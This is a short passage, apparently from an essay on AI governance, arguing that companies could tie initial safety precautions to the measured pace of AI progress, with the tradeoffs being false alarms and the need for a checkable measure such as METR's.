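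Companies could avoid part of the problem by basing the first precautions on the pace alone. When the pace of progress doubles, safety researchers have half as long to test each advance, whatever the cause. Companies would still need to find the cause to forecast the next year and choose a remedy, but they could not delay the precautions by arguing about it. This approach would produce some false alarms when a speed-up was about to end by itself. It would also require a measure of pace that outsiders can check, and the one METR published ranges from 1.1 to 2.9.
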